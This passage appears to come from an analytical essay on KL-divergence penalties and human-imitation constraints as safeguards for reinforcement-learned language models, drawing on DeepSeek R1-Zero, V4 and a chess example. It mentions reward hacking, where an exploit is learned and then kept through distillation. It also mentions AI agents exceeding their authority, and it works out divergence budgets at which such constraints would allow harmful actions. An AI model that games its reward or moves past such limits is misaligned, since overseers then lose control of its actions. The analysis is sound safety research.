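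*LoGRA* (2026) is one of the few recipes with explicit KL figures, but these too apply to single updates. Accuracy late in training averaged 70.3% with no KL limit, 63.4% with a limit of 0.0015 per update and 71.0% with a limit of 0.00015. Each setting had only two runs, so the gain from the tighter limit may be due to chance. These limits are also a poor guide to how far the model ended up from where it began. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 800 updates in the same direction can produce 640,000 times the divergence of one. At 0.00015 per update, the total divergence would be 96, while updates that cancelled out would leave almost none.

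Sampling gives some protection even without a penalty, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training. If a harmful strategy had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any answer, and training didn't change that chance, the strategy would appear in only about one in 190 such training runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 also excludes the least likely tokens during training, much as BCQ drops rare actions. But both protections depend on the model's current probabilities, which training changes. A strategy that is very unlikely at first can become common through a series of small changes that each earn a little more reward.

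To build its V4 models, DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate experts in different subjects. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' predictions on the student's own outputs. GRPO can be used without a KL penalty, as in *Planner-R1*, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone whether the experts had one. Distillation moves the student towards policies that have already been optimised for reward. If an expert had learned to exploit its reward, staying close to that expert would preserve the exploit.

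The statement by Cohen and colleagues is therefore false as a description of all leading models, though it fits the older recipes behind InstructGPT and its successors. It is hard to check for the most capable closed models, because their developers seldom publish such details. *DAPO* says that even the R1 report conceals key parts of the training. Reports of AI agents exceeding their authority can't supply the missing details unless the developer discloses which constraint the agent was under, what the reference was and how much divergence it allowed.

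The theorem doesn't depend on how many developers use the penalty. An agent trained without a reference model has no predictor to exploit, but it also has no constraint, so any protection has to come from the reward, the sampling process or controls outside the agent.

### Whether human-like action rules out superhuman work

Critics object that constraining an AI system to human-like action works only until someone wants it to do what people can't. They think designers of a superhuman system will need to specify good and bad outcomes more directly. Their objection gains support from the earlier argument that reward extrapolates further than behaviour, since a designer can reward a win at chess even if no person would consider the winning moves.

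DeepSeek similarly argues that making models replicate human reasoning caps their performance and keeps them from finding better ways to reason that aren't human-like. So it trained R1-Zero without first fine-tuning it on human examples of reasoning, and the model surpassed the average human competitor on the AIME. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause, since R1-Zero still started from a model that had learned from human text and was trained with a weak KL penalty.

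R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples in a more conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model's behaviour more human-like but slightly reduced its performance. However, a preference for one language is much weaker than a constraint meant to exclude every plan a person would reject.

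In the chess example, how far the agent must diverge from a predictor of human play depends on whether it must play particular moves or only win. Suppose a strong program plays 40 moves, and the predictor gives 35 of them a probability of 50% each and the other five 1% each. Playing exactly those moves requires a divergence of 47 nats. If the agent only has to win, the divergence required depends on how often the predictor would win by itself. Against an opponent the predictor beats once in 1,000 games, the agent can win every time with a divergence of 6.9 nats, mostly using moves people do play. If the predictor would win only once in 10³⁰ games, the agent needs 69 nats.

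The critics' objection is therefore weakest for work that people occasionally do well and an agent could do well every time. An agent that always wrote emails as good as the worker's best in 1,000 would be usefully superhuman. The objection is much stronger for achievements that people would almost never manage. If a research team following its usual methods had a one-in-a-million chance of curing a disease within a year, making the cure certain would require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, almost the same as for the 20-bit switch. A KL limit that allowed the cure would therefore allow the switch too.

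The main reply is that imitation may extrapolate as well as reward does. A predictor that has learned why stronger players choose better moves might give a reasonable probability to good moves that no player in its data has made. A limit of the same number of nats would then allow more skill. The chess results of Jacob and colleagues give this some support, since look-ahead improved predictions of strong players' moves. But those players were human, so the result doesn't establish how well the predictor would extrapolate beyond people. Behaviour that naturally extends what people do can also be unsafe. A predictor that gives more probability to skilled plans in general may do the same for skilled harmful plans, which the constraint would then penalize less, unless the predictor has also learned which plans the demonstrators would refuse to carry out.

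Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say their proposal offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible performance. Because the proposal uses the pessimistic imitator, designers could allow hundreds of nats for useful work without making possible any action that the demonstrators would never take, as long as the imitator's guarantee holds.

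Even the larger budget doesn't permit every useful action. A single plausible model can block a brilliant chess move, and the person the agent then asks may not recognise the move as good.
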